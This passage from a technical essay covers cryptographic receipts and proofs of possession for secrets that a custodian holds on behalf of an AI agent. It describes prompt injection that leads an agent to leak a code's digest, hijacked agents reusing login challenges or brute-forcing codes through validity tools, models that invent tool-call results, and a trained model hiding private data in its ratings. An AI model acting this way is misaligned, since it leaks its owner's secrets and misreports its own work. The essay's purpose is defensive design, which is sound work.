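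The agent could reveal the code without bad intentions. If its owner asks "what was the code on that card?", a resourceful model might notice the digest and work out the code from it. An attacker could also use a prompt injection to make the agent send the digest to a website, then guess the code there. A filter that searches outgoing text for the code would miss the digest, just as it would miss the code written backwards.

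### Adding a secret nonce

The fix is to include an unguessable value in the hash computation. Zhu and Chang (2026) do this in *ClaimReceipt* for a different kind of secret, the highest price a simulated buyer would have paid. Their receipts are for experiments in which AI agents trade with each other, and an auditor may later need to check that price. Because the price has few plausible values, they rule out hashing it alone.

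For the gift card, their construction works like this:

1. The custodian asks the operating system for 32 random bytes, the nonce *n*, and uses them for this commitment only.
2. It joins a tag, the length of the secret and the secret itself into one message.
3. It computes *c* = HMAC-SHA256ₙ(tag ‖ length ‖ secret) and puts *c* in the receipt.
4. It encrypts *n* along with the secret and stores them.

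With the invented code from the earlier example, the message could look like this, with the length in hexadecimal:

```text
tag      gift-card-code-v1
length   00 00 00 00 00 00 00 10
secret   K7QM2XRP94TDWZ8H
```

The tag identifies what kind of thing the custodian is committing to. Without one, a commitment made for a four-digit card PIN could pass as a commitment to a four-digit door code. *AEX* (2026), a format for signed records of calls to language models, likewise uses separate tags for requests, responses and several other objects.

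The length is the number of bytes in the secret, always written as eight bytes. It marks where the tag ends. If the custodian left it out, the tag `card-v1` followed by the secret `2345` would give the same bytes as the tag `card-v12` followed by `345`, so one commitment would match both pairs. *A2A-ForensicTrace* puts a zero byte after the tag for the same purpose.

HMAC-SHA256 runs the hash function twice, with the nonce as its key. If *m* is the message and H is SHA-256, then

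*c* = H((*n* ⊕ opad) ‖ H((*n* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m*))

where ipad and opad are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and zeros pad *n* to 64 bytes. The formula shows why the commitment is still binding. Suppose the custodian found two openings with different secrets and the same *c*. If the inputs to the outer hash differ, the custodian has found two inputs to SHA-256 with one output. If they are the same, then the nonces and the inner hashes are the same too, so two different messages must have produced one inner hash, and the custodian has again found a collision in SHA-256.

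The nonce makes the commitment hiding. Without it, a thief can't tell a right guess from a wrong one, even for a four-digit PIN, because testing a guess requires the right nonce out of 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. This assumes that HMAC's outputs look random to anyone who doesn't have the key. Collision resistance alone wouldn't be enough, because a collision-resistant function can still leak part of its input.

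*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a similar hash, SHA-256(tag ‖ salt ‖ item hash), in which the salt is also 32 secret bytes. It doesn't need a length field because the salt and the item hash each have a fixed size. The paper's protocol, NoCherry, lets someone with a private dataset commit to every item and later open a random sample for auditors.

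All of this depends on *n* being unpredictable. For the 1,392 older records they imported, Zhu and Chang used deterministic test nonces, which make a test easy to repeat. A live custodian can't use them, because anyone who learned the rule could recompute the nonce and start guessing codes again. In Zhu and Chang's live test of 30 transactions, producing the complete receipts, including encryption and signatures, added only 0.021 percent to the time the model took.

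### Who gets the opening

The opening consists of the code and *n*, so anyone who receives it can spend the card. The owner can have the custodian release it to their phone at any time, and the app then recomputes *c* and compares it with the value in the receipt. If the two differ, the custodian has returned something other than what it committed to.

Anyone else should usually see the opening only after the secret has stopped working. In a dispute over a stolen card, somebody has already redeemed the card, so the code is worthless and the owner can show the opening to the shop, the brand or a court. The owner of an API key should replace the key before showing the opening. An auditor who has to check a secret that still works becomes one more party that could have leaked it. Zhu and Chang encrypt their openings to a separate auditor's key for this reason, though they acknowledge that one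 operator holds all the keys in their prototype.

An auditor of a large custodian can check a sample of openings rather than all of them. NoCherry picks the sample with a public random value that appears only after the data holder has committed, so the holder can't choose which items to show. If 50 of 1,000 commitments are bad, a 10 percent sample has a 99.6 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one is bad, the chance is 10 percent. A custodian could offer this audit for cards that customers have already spent.

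The nonce needs protection even when it is stored or sent without the code. Someone who has *n* and *c* but not the code can test guesses as fast as the hardware allows, to within a small constant factor, so writing the nonce to a debugging log is as bad as putting a plain digest in the receipt. Like the code, the nonce should stay out of the agent's context.

If the custodian loses *n*, the gift card still works, but the receipt no longer proves anything about it. The custodian can hand over the right sixteen characters but cannot show that they are right. A dishonest custodian could also claim to have lost *n* whenever a check would expose it.

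When Zhu and Chang withheld all the openings in a test, their verifier could still confirm that no transaction was missing, but it marked the eight claims that depended on private data as inconclusive. Karamuk and colleagues instead tell auditors to count an item without an opening as failed. That is the better rule for a custodian, because the custodian controls whether *n* survives. Better still, the custodian can encrypt *n* to the owner's phone on the day of purchase, so that the owner can check the code without relying on the custodian's backups.

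### Public salts and shared keys

Developers who have stored passwords may want to add a salt, a random value stored next to each digest and not kept secret. The salt forces a thief to attack each digest separately instead of comparing one guess with a million digests. It doesn't protect a single short code, because the thief can include the salt in every guess and still find the 10-digit code in less than half a second.

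The word "salt" causes confusion because other systems keep their salts secret. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines a standard for digital credentials whose holder can reveal some fields and withhold others. The issuer signs a salted digest of each field, and the holder discloses the salt only together with the field's value. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' guide to the standard, *selective disclosure mechanics*, gives the example of an age between 18 and 100, which an attacker could recover from an unsalted digest in at most 83 guesses. The guide requires at least 128 random bits for each salt and forbids reusing one. Such a salt serves the same purpose as *n*.

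Password storage also uses deliberately slow hash functions, such as bcrypt. Specops reports 304,800 bcrypt hashes per second on the RTX 5090 at a low work factor. A higher work factor makes bcrypt slower, and *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025), a thread on Hashcat's forum, reports about 9,900 per second at a common one. At that speed a 10-digit code lasts up to 12 days. That is much longer than half a second, but the owner in the test case won't want the code for a month, and a thief can add more graphics cards.

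A custodian could also use one secret key *k* for all its receipts and compute HMAC-SHA256 of each code under *k*. Outsiders couldn't guess even a short code, and the custodian would have only one value to store. But to let someone check a receipt, the custodian has to reveal *k*, and that person can then guess the short codes on every other receipt. If it keeps *k* secret, nobody can check a receipt without trusting the custodian. A leak of *k* would expose every receipt, whereas a leaked nonce exposes one.

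NoCherry's software uses a reasonable compromise, deriving all the salts in one commitment from a single secret. A custodian could similarly compute each nonce as HMAC-SHA256 of the receipt's number under a master key. Revealing one nonce then doesn't expose the master key or the other nonces, and the custodian has to back up only the master key. But if the custodian loses that key, it loses every nonce that isn't stored elsewhere, and a thief who steals the key can attack all the receipts. A custodian that already stores an encrypted record for every secret can avoid these risks by adding 32 random bytes to each record, which seems like little extra storage.

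### Equal digests and visible characters

Someone who never guesses a secret can still learn from its digest whether it matches another secret. The same secret always has the same plain digest, so if an owner reuses one password for two accounts, anybody who sees both receipts can tell.

Sometimes a designer wants a hash to be searchable. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a system in which the services an agent calls publish receipts in a public log. The unencrypted part of each receipt contains a plain SHA-256 hash of the agent's authorisation token, so that the owner can search for it. The token is too long and random to guess, but readers of the log can group receipts by token and see how busy each agent is. Any service that has received the token can also find the receipts that other services published for the same token.

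Fresh nonces remove the link, because two commitments to the same code look unrelated. They also hide whether a shop has sold the same code twice, which the owner might want to know. The custodian can check for this by comparing the codes when they arrive, before it makes the commitments.

Displaying the last four characters, as Genstore does, is most damaging for short codes. *Gift Card Object*, from the website builder Wix, describes gift card codes of 8 to 20 characters, displayed in a form like `****-****-****-4444`, with the last four characters repeated in a separate field. This is a sensible way to help merchants find a card, but if an eight-character code uses 32 symbols, showing half of it cuts the possibilities from about a trillion to about a million, which the graphics card can try in roughly 40 microseconds. Wix also lets merchants choose their own codes, and a code like `SUMMER25`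 has much less entropy than its length suggests.

A receipt with a nonce-based commitment can show the last four characters of the card's code, because a thief still can't test guesses against the commitment. Those characters do help someone guess the code on the brand's website, so for a short code the receipt should leave them out and identify the card by its order number.

### A digest of the whole response

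Many receipt systems hash whole messages instead of single secrets. The design in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) stores a SHA-256 hash of each tool's raw output to catch models that invent the results of tool calls. A whole message is longer than a sixteen-character secret, but the extra length adds no protection if the thief already has most of the message.

In the shop's example response, the agent already knows everything outside the withheld `redemption` object, and every field inside it follows from the code. The agent can therefore test each candidate code by filling it in, working out the fields that depend on it, and hashing the result. Because the code is the only unknown, the digest of the whole response is about as easy to guess as the code. The extra length slows the search a little. SHA-256 processes input in 64-byte blocks, and the example fills five blocks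 where a bare code fills one, so the search for a 10-digit code would take about two seconds.

A response might also contain a random transaction number that the thief doesn't know, which would make guessing much harder. The custodian shouldn't count on that, because the number may also appear in an email or on the order page.

Sello also uses plain SHA-256 digests of whole inputs and outputs, but puts them in the part of the receipt that only the owner can decrypt. This protects them from readers of the log until the owner decrypts a receipt and pastes it into a chat to ask the agent what it means. A custodian that wants to record the entire response can use the nonce-based construction, with the response in place of the code.

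### When one space looks like fraud

A hash doesn't show how different two inputs are. If the custodian commits to `K7QM2XRP94TDWZ8H` and later presents `K7QM-2XRP-94TD-WZ8H`, the check fails just as it would if someone had stolen the code and substituted another. The simplest precaution is to commit to the bytes the shop sent, keep them unchanged, and add hyphens only when showing the code to the owner.

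It gets harder when the secret has several parts. Suppose a card has a code and a PIN, and the custodian commits to both as a JSON object. These two lines contain the same data but have different digests:

```json
{"code": "K7QM2XRP94TDWZ8H", "pin": "0427"}
{"pin":"0427","code":"K7QM2XRP94TDWZ8H"}
```

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785; Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) gives rules for writing any such object in one way. A program removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names, writes each number in a fixed form and encodes the text as UTF-8. Both lines above then become `{"code":"K7QM2XRP94TDWZ8H","pin":"0427"}`. ClaimReceipt and *AEX* build on these rules.

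The rules for numbers don't apply to text in quotation marks. The numbers 25.00 and 25 have the same canonical form, but the strings `"25.00"` and `"25"` do not. Verification can fail if software converts a string to another type and back. In an example by Rundgren and colleagues, it fails after the string `"055"` becomes `"55"` and a timestamp gains three zeros. The PIN `0427` could lose its zero in the same way. Codes and PINs should still always be strings, because many programs can't represent every whole number above 9,007,199,254,740,991 exactly and might change the last digit of a sixteen-digit code sent as a number.

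Accented letters can also cause trouble, because Unicode allows two ways of writing *ü* that look identical on a screen, and the RFC requires programs to leave text unchanged. This can matter for a password, though it rarely does for gift card codes.

Both sides also have to use the same rules to turn a record into bytes. *A2A-ForensicTrace* sorts field names and removes spaces with its own serializer, which it does not claim fully implements the RFC. A verifier who used a standard library might get different bytes for some records and conclude that somebody had altered them.

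Fett and colleagues avoid the problem by having the issuer encode each field and its salt as a string and hash exactly that string. The holder later sends the same string to the verifier, who can check it without rebuilding any JSON. A custodian can likewise store the exact message it committed to as part of the opening. It could also commit separately to the code and the PIN, each with its own nonce, so that it can open one without revealing the other.

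### Committing to the wrong thing

A binding commitment holds the custodian to one secret, but the custodian can still make several commitments for the same purchase. A dishonest custodian could prepare two receipts, one for the real code and one for a code it has already spent, and later produce whichever suits it. Karamuk and colleagues deal with a similar trick in audits by having independent servers accept only one commitment under each agreed name. For a gift card, the order number could serve as the name. Alternatively, the custodian could send the owner the receipt as soon as the code arrives, before it knows whether there will be a dispute.

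The committed string also may not have come from the shop. The custodian could commit to sixteen invented characters, and the receipt would look the same. It could even publish 32 random bytes with no secret behind them, and nobody would notice until the owner asked for an opening. If a card fails, the owner can learn something by comparing the opening with the shop's record of what it sent, but only if the shop kept a record and is willing to show it.

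Even if *c* was computed from the genuine code, it stays the same after somebody redeems the card or the custodian deletes the code, so the owner needs fresh tests to check that the code is still valid and that the custodian still has it.

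## Proving that the secret is held and works

A month after the purchase, the owner might ask the custodian to prove that it still has the gift card code. Sending the commitment *c* again would not prove this, because anyone who has the receipt can copy *c* from it. At best, a digest shows that somebody once had the secret and hashed it.

Some online storage services mistakenly accepted a file's hash as proof that a customer had the file. *Proofs of Ownership in Remote Storage Systems* (Halevi, Harnik and colleagues, 2011) describes services that save bandwidth by not uploading a file that another customer has already stored. The new customer's program sends the file's hash, and if the service recognises it, the service adds the customer as an owner. The hash was in effect a bearer secret, so an attacker who knew only the hash could claim a huge file and download all of it.

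Halevi and colleagues' remedy is to test whether the customer has the file itself. One of their solutions uses a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes each block of the file, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. The service keeps that value and requests a few blocks at random. The customer's program returns them with the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the final value. Someone missing half the blocks has about a one in a million chance of being able to return 20 blocks chosen at random.

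Sampling blocks doesn't work for a gift card, because all sixteen characters fit in one block and any answer would reveal the whole code. But a random question is still useful, because the custodian can't answer it with something it saved earlier. A proof of possession is evidence that a party holds a secret when asked, without handing it over. How to make one depends on the kind of secret and what the verifier already knows.

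### Signing a fresh challenge

Private keys are the easy case, because the custodian can prove it holds the key by signing a fresh nonce from the verifier. The wallet that pays for the gift card can do this for the shop. The proof takes two messages and one signature, and the verifier needs the right public key and a nonce that nobody could have predicted.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) is an internet standard that extends this protection to access tokens. The custodian generates a key pair and signs its request for a token, and the service ties the new token to the public key. Each later request carries the token and a fresh signature over the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the private key.

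A token that an agent acquires this way is not a bearer secret, so a harness that accidentally lets the model read it does much less damage. But the service has to enforce the signature requirement. According to the standard, a server unfamiliar with DPoP would probably accept the same token without a signature.

The server's nonce is optional in DPoP, and leaving it out weakens the proof. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs requests with future dates on a bank computer, then takes them to another machine that doesn't have the key. A valid signature then shows only that the sender has a signed request. A custodian could do the same by signing a year of monthly statements and then deleting the key. An unpredictable nonce from the server prevents signing in advance. If a request lacks one, the server rejects it and supplies a nonce for the next attempt, which adds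 a round trip. The server can avoid repeating this by including the next nonce in each successful response.

An owner's app can send the custodian its own challenges to sign. The signature shows that the custodian can get signatures from the key, but not where the key is, because the custodian could forward the challenge to someone else who holds the key.

A hijacked agent could take a login challenge from a real service, present it to the custodian as a possession check, and use the signature to log in. To prevent this, the custodian can put a fixed tag such as `custody-check-v1` before every nonce it signs for a possession check, so that the signature won't be valid for a login.

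### When the verifier knows the secret too

A gift card code has no public key, but the shop that sold it may still have a copy. The shop can send a fresh challenge *x*, and the custodian returns

*y* = HMAC-SHA256ₛ(*x*)

where the key *s* is the code. The shop computes the same value and compares. This is very cheap, and an old answer is useless for a new challenge.

However, anyone who records *x* and *y* can test guesses at the code against them. The challenge is fresh but not secret, so it doesn't hide the code the way the secret nonce in a commitment does. The gaming card from the earlier comparison could try all 10¹² possible codes in about two and a half minutes. The two sides should therefore use an encrypted connection or a password-authenticated key exchange, a protocol in which an eavesdropper learns nothing useful and an impostor gets one guess per attempt.

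The owner usually doesn't have the code, but the shop could prepare checks in advance. On the day of purchase, it could send the owner's phone twelve random challenges with their correct answers. Each month the phone sends one challenge to the custodian and compares the reply with the correct answer. The custodian can't save the answers and delete the code, because it receives each challenge only when the phone sends it. The phone has to keep the unused pairs away from the agent, which could work out a short code by testing guesses against any one of them.

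### Proving knowledge of the opening

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The custodian could use one to prove that it knows a code and a random value that open the commitment in the receipt. The verifier needs only the receipt to check the proof.

The simplest version needs a different kind of commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen. It uses a mathematical group with a prime number *p* of elements, in which nobody knows a practical way to find *k* from *g*ᵏ. Everyone agrees on two elements, *g* and *h*, chosen so that nobody knows which power of *g* equals *h*. The custodian treats the code as a number *s*, picks a random number *r*, and computes *C* = *g*ˢ*h*ʳ. To prove that it knows *s* and *r*:

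1. The custodian picks random numbers *a* and *b* and sends *T* = *g*ᵃ*h*ᵇ.
2. The verifier sends a random number *e*.
3. The custodian returns *u* = *a* + *es* and *v* = *b* + *er*, both modulo *p*.
4. The verifier checks that *g*ᵘ*h*ᵛ = *T* · *C*ᵉ.

An honest custodian always passes, because both sides of the last equation multiply out to the same thing. A custodian without the code could prepare an answer for one value of *e*, but not for two, because if it had answers *u* and *u*′ for two values *e* and *e*′ with the same *T*, it could compute the code as (*u* − *u*′)/(*e* − *e*′) modulo *p*.

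The verifier learns nothing about the code because it could have produced the whole exchange alone, by picking *u*, *v* and *e* first and then calculating a *T* that fits. For the same reason, a recording of the exchange wouldn't convince anyone else. If an auditor has to check the proof later, the custodian can use the Fiat–Shamir technique and compute *e* as a hash of *C*, *T* and a fresh nonce from the auditor.

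All this takes a few milliseconds at most. But a large quantum computer could find the power of *g* that equals *h*, and a custodian with one could then open *C* to any code. The HMAC commitment doesn't have this weakness, but proving knowledge of its opening requires a general-purpose proof system that expresses every step of SHA-256 as arithmetic.

*VET Your Agent* (2025), which proposes ways to verify an agent's work without trusting the computer that runs it, estimates that such systems take 100 to 10,000 times as long as the original computation. The ratio could be higher for SHA-256, which these systems handle inefficiently. But an HMAC takes only about a microsecond, and an owner who requests a proof once a month can wait a few seconds. Paying someone to write and check the proof software costs more than running it.

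None of this works if the custodian has encrypted the code for the owner's phone and deleted the original, because it no longer has the code. It can instead send the ciphertext to the phone, which decrypts it and checks the code against the receipt. This is probably the most sensible method for a 25-dollar card anyway, since the owner is entitled to see the code and a proof that hides it is mainly useful for convincing other people.

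### Trusted hardware and arbiters

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The manufacturer builds a signing key into the chip, which uses it to sign the program's output along with a hash of the program. If the custodian's software runs in an enclave, the owner can send a nonce, and the program can decrypt the code, recompute *c* and return a signed statement that the code matches *c*. This is fast and works for any kind of secret, but the verifier must trust the chip and understand what the program does.

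Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) use enclaves to issue credentials in *πCreds*. They cite a practical attack that extracts the signing key by tapping the connection between processor and memory, which lets the attacker sign any statement. They therefore assume that the enclave runs where no attacker can touch the hardware, such as a reputable cloud provider's data centre. That assumption fails if the custodian keeps the machine in its own office, because the party that has to prove its honesty can then touch the hardware. The operator could also delete the encrypted file a minute after the enclave has answered.

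The custodian can instead reveal the opening to an arbiter both sides trust. This needs no new cryptography but, like any release of the opening, is best done after the secret has stopped working.

With an API key, the owner can also test the custodian by sending it a nonce. The custodian uses the key to write the nonce somewhere in the owner's account, for example in the name of an empty folder, and the owner logs in separately to look for it. If the provider's log records that this key created the folder, the owner knows that the key works and that the custodian can use it. The key needs permission to make the change, which the agent's task may not otherwise require.

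| Secret | Most practical proof of possession | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift card code | Sending the code or its ciphertext to the owner's phone | The owner | The phone then has access to the code |
| Password | Zero-knowledge proof of the opening | Anyone with the receipt | Needs special software |
| API key | Writing a nonce to the account | Anyone who can see the account and its log | Needs permission to write |
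| Private key | Signature on a tagged nonce | Anyone with the public key | Doesn't show where the key is |

### Checking that the secret works

A custodian could pass any of these tests while holding a code that someone has already used, so the owner also needs the party that honours the code to confirm that it still works.

If the brand has a balance page, the custodian can enter the code there and record the balance with the time, such as "25.00 dollars at 14:05 on 3 March", because somebody could spend the card a minute later. The custodian should take the page's address from its own settings, since a fake balance page is an easy way to steal codes.

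This check is most useful right after capture. If the balance was 25 dollars on the day of purchase and zero a month later, somebody spent it in between. Without the first reading, the owner can't tell a theft from a code that never worked, and loses the chance to complain to the shop while the order is recent.

To test an API key, the custodian can make an authenticated call like Bitrefill's `ping`. The call shouldn't change anything, cost money or return private data. Success shows only that the service recognises the key. The key might still lack a permission the owner needs, or the account might have run out of credit.

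A check can fail for reasons other than a bad key. HTTP status 401 usually means that the service rejected the key, while 403 often means that it recognised the key but refused the action. Status 429 means that there were too many requests. Neither a 429 nor a timeout is evidence that the key has stopped working, and a custodian that reported either as a cancelled key would lead the owner to investigate a theft that hadn't happened.

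Some secrets can't be tested without harm. Entering a one-time recovery code uses it up, and several failed logins may lock an account. The accurate status for these secrets is "not tested".

### When a check helps the agent guess

A validity check can help an agent work out a code it isn't supposed to read. Suppose the custodian offers a tool that takes any string and reports whether the brand accepts it as a card. If the last four characters of an eight-character code are visible, the agent could try the million or so possibilities for the other four in about 29 hours at ten checks per second. The brand might block an ordinary visitor much sooner, but it may allow more requests from a custodian that checks cards for many customers. A hijacked agent could also use the tool to search for strangers' cards.

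The custodian can prevent this by accepting only handles. The agent can then ask whether `sec_q81vn4` still works, but can't propose a code of its own.

A tool that compares the agent's guess with the stored code is even more dangerous if it reports partial matches. An agent that can test one character at a time needs at most 16 × 32 = 512 guesses to recover a sixteen-character code.

The custodian can limit its answers to `works`, `spent` and `unknown`, and reuse a recent result when the agent asks again. Proofs of possession should go directly to the owner's app, so the agent can't use them to test guesses at the secret.

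### Showing that the code came from the shop

A successful balance check shows that a code works, but not that it is the one the shop sent for this order. The custodian might have kept a 100-dollar code and substituted a valid 25-dollar one.

The shop can rule this out by making the commitment itself. It picks the secret nonce, computes *c*, and signs *c* together with the order number, product and amount. It sends the code and nonce to the custodian, and anyone can check the signature. The shop needs some new software and has to make one signature per order. If the shop is a reseller, the signature shows what it sent, but the brand could still reject the code.

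*A Stateless and Secure Delivery versus Payment across two Blockchains* (Fries and Kohl-Landgraf, 2023) describes an interface that does not reveal the secret until someone needs it. The interface is meant to let a buyer on one blockchain pay a seller on another without either being able to cheat. In simpler schemes, a participant claims an asset by submitting a secret key, but other people can see the key before the transaction is final. If the payment fails at that moment, the buyer may still learn the key and collect the asset without paying.

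Their solution is a decryption service with three functions. `requestEncryptedHashedKey` generates a random key *K* inside the service and returns only an encrypted copy, E(*K*), and a hash, H(*K*). `verify` takes E(*K*) and returns the hash and the transaction it belongs to without revealing *K*, so both parties can check that E(*K*) and H(*K*) come from the same key. `decrypt` returns *K* only to the contract named inside it. The buyer and seller prepare one key for a successful payment and another for a failed one. The service releases the key that matches the payment's outcome, and that key sends the asset to the buyer or back to the seller.

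A gift card shop could use the same interface. The agent would receive an encrypted code and a commitment, the owner could verify that they match, and the shop would decrypt the code only for the owner. Fries and Kohl-Landgraf can use a plain hash because their keys are random, but a shop would have to use a commitment with a secret nonce.

The name inside the key also stops an attacker from copying somebody else's E(*K*) into a new transaction, cancelling that transaction and having the service decrypt the key. A shop should likewise put the order number and the owner's identity inside the ciphertext, so that an agent can't submit another customer's code for decryption. Everyone still has to trust the decryption service, although Fries and Kohl-Landgraf suggest dividing it among several operators, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to decrypt anything.

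### Proofs about a TLS session

Most shops won't change their software for this, but the custodian can sometimes prove what an unmodified shop sent. It connects to the shop through TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A recording of the connection doesn't prove what the shop sent, because TLS gives both sides the same session keys, and the custodian could use them to forge a response from the shop.

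*VET Your Agent* uses TLSNotary, which adds a second party called a notary. The custodian and the notary run the customer's side of the TLS session together. Neither can complete it alone, but only the custodian can read the messages. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript without seeing the contents. The custodian can then reveal some parts of the transcript to a verifier and hide others.

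For the gift card, the custodian would reveal the order number, status, product and amount, and hide its login token and the code. It could later open the hidden code for the owner, who would see that it is the one the shop sent. If the notary's format protects each hidden part with its own random value, the part of the transcript that hides the code can serve as the commitment in the receipt. Otherwise, the custodian needs another proof that the hidden characters and *c* contain the same code.

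A dishonest custodian could also hide a field the verifier needs to see, such as one marking the order as a test. The verifier should decide beforehand which fields the custodian may hide and insist on seeing the rest.

In tests with five language model services, *VET Your Agent* found that using a notary made the first message 16 to 77 percent slower. Those figures seem to exclude most of the time it takes to set up the connection with the notary. For one isolated call to a small Mistral model, the total time rose from 0.90 to 2.93 seconds. A gift card purchase is closer to an isolated call, so the threefold increase is the better estimate, though two extra seconds hardly matter when delivery can take minutes. The public notary in the tests also limited each session to 4 KB sent and 16 KB received, which is enough for a short order response but not for many web pages.

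The notary has to be honest. If it colludes with the custodian, or a thief steals its signing key, someone can forge proof of a conversation that never took place. The owner should therefore choose the notary, and a custodian should never act as its own notary. Running the notary in an enclave added about 12 percent to the total time in the tests.

The system also doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent, so a custodian could present last month's proof of a full balance after somebody has spent it. Age doesn't matter for a proof that the shop sent a particular code, since that fact doesn't change. To show that a balance proof is recent, the custodian can put the owner's nonce in an extra request header and reveal it with the balance, provided the brand's server ignores that header.

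Some systems can prove a statement about a field without revealing the field, for example that a balance is at least 25 dollars. Breckenridge and colleagues trace this approach to DECO, a 2020 system that combines joint computation with zero-knowledge proofs. *TrustedARI* (2026) argues that proving things about an entire request and response can require a prohibitive amount of computation. Its setting is harder than a custodian's because an intermediary has to help write the agent's requests. A custodian writes its own requests and needs to prove statements about only a few short fields.

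*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a zero-knowledge proof that a session with a named server decrypts to data matching a public hash. The proof can work only if someone other than the client fixed the encrypted messages before the client had the session keys. Otherwise the client could forge a response and prove that it decrypts correctly.

### An enclave in place of the notary

*πCreds* uses an enclave instead of a notary. The enclave logs in to a website with the user's access token, fetches the data and gives it to a language model, which answers a fixed question such as whether the user has a stable income. The enclave then signs the answer, the source and the question, but not the token. The website doesn't have to change. A custodian could use such an enclave to show that an order page lists a delivered 25-dollar card.

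Breckenridge and colleagues ran their prototype in Google's cloud, where Google signs the attestation and builds the software, so a verifier has to trust Google as well as the chip. They also assume that the websites don't collude with the user, and that attackers can't exploit side channels such as timing during the brief period when the enclave has the user's data. A custodian that kept readable codes in an enclave for a month would give attackers far longer, so it should load each code only when it needs it.

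Breckenridge and colleagues don't report how long a credential takes to issue or what it costs. *VET Your Agent* gives a rough idea of the delay, since routing requests through an enclave there added at most 18 percent. Breckenridge and colleagues did measure how much an attacker must spend to get a misleading credential. In one test, a model rated people's knowledge of electronics from 1 to 10 using their Amazon purchases. Without an attack, its ratings differed from those of larger models by 0.45 points on average. When an attacker added up to 20 dollars of carefully chosen real purchases, the difference grew to 1.24 points, even though the enclave worked correctly.

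Ordinary code can read the status and amount of a gift card order, so the order doesn't need this kind of judgement. Breckenridge and colleagues themselves recommend code for structured facts. The best small model they tested found the highest price among 50 purchases only 83 percent of the time.

Putting a model in the enclave would also let another model read the code, and a malicious one could hide what it reads in its answers. In another test, the researchers trained a model to reveal buyers' gender through its ratings. It succeeded for 97 to 100 percent of buyers when it could give any rating, and for 55 to 65 percent when the rating had to stay within five points of the normal one on a 100-point scale. Free text would leave much more room to hide a code.

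### Why nobody can prove that there is no copy

No proof of possession can show that the custodian is the only one with the code. A custodian that gives a copy to a friend who keeps quiet still has the code and can send exactly the same messages as one that never shared it, so it passes any test that an honest custodian could pass. Stronger cryptography can't help, because the verifier sees no difference between the two cases.

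An enclave can run a program that has no function for exporting secrets. If the enclave generated a private key itself and the hardware is sound, this is good evidence that no copy of the key exists. A gift card code existed before it reached the enclave, so the same evidence can't rule out copies made earlier.

### Replacing the secret after capture

An owner gets closest to exclusive possession by making earlier copies useless. With an API key, the custodian asks the provider for a new key, captures it like any other acquired secret, and tests it. The custodian then switches its stored record to the new key, cancels the old key, and checks that the provider rejects it. Testing the new key before cancelling the old one avoids locking the owner out.

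If the agent briefly saw the original key, replacing it solves that problem too. The custodian can open the old commitment to show an auditor which key it cancelled, and the auditor can confirm that it no longer works. At first, the only known holders of the new key are the provider and the custodian.

A thief may have used the old key before the custodian cancelled it. If that key had permission to create others, the thief could have made one, so the owner should review every key on the account. Changing a password may not lock a thief out either, because some services leave existing sessions logged in. The owner also shouldn't reveal an old password after changing it, because it may still open another account.

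The owner of a gift card can redeem its code into an account on the day of purchase, which makes any copies of the code worthless. Some brands also let a holder move the balance to a new card. The reseller never receives the new code, so only the brand and the custodian know it. A custodian that moves the balance within seconds leaves a thief very little time to use the old code. But not every brand offers transfers, and the custodian may need access to an account with the brand.

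Exclusivity matters much less when a secret is tied to a person or key. In Fries and Kohl-Landgraf's scheme, a stranger who learns a released key gains nothing, because the contract will deliver the asset only to the buyer or the seller. A DPoP token is likewise useless to a thief because it is tied to a key. Redeeming a gift card ties the money to a particular account. If the card is a present for a colleague, the owner can't redeem it, so the code stays a bearer secret until the colleague does.

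## Who must sign the receipt

The commitment in the gift card receipt means little until somebody takes responsibility for it by signing it. The signature shows who made the statement, but not whether it is true. If a custodian signs a receipt for a card it never bought, the signature still verifies.

The agent, the harness, the custodian and the issuer could each sign. They differ in which lies they could still tell:

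| Signer | What a valid signature rules out | Lies the signer can still tell |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Changes by anyone else after signing | Almost any, including a purchase that never happened |
| Harness | Inventions by the model | Whoever runs the harness can invent, alter or leave out purchases |
| Custodian | Inventions by the agent or its harness | It can commit to the wrong code, invent an order or leave out a receipt |
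| Issuer | Inventions by anyone on the owner's side | It can deliver a spent code, or deny a sale by refusing to sign |

The middle column holds only if each signer keeps its key away from the parties above it in the table.

### The agent and its harness

Figuera names the Agent Passport System as a design in which the agent signs the record of its own actions. The signature identifies which agent made a claim, which is useful when several agents work together. But the agent's code must be able to use the key, so a prompt injection that controls the agent can also get a valid signature on a record of a purchase that never happened.

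The harness is better placed to sign the receipt because it runs the tool calls and receives their results. In NabaOS, the system described in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the harness records the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, and a few facts from the output, such as the number of results, after each call. It then computes an HMAC with a key the model doesn't have. NabaOS compares the model's reply with these receipts. If the model claims to have bought a card and there is no receipt for a purchase, NabaOS flags the claim.

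The paper's test used 1,800 simulated replies in four languages, 1,200 of them with a deliberate error. NabaOS caught 94.2 percent of the references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6 percent of the wrong counts. The reported overall detection rate was 91 percent, with false alarms on 4 percent of the correct replies and about 12 milliseconds of delay. The overall rate looks a little high, because the six types of error were equally common and their separate rates average 87 percent. Checking for a receipt should catch every invented call, so the misses presumably come from interpreting the model's text. As the paper acknowledges, real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

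NabaOS would not protect the gift card code, because the harness puts the tool's raw output into the model's prompt. A custodian would have to filter the shop's response before it reached the prompt.

Its receipts also can't convince outsiders. An HMAC uses the same key to make and check a receipt, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. That is acceptable for a program that checks its own model, but a shop or a court needs a digital signature.

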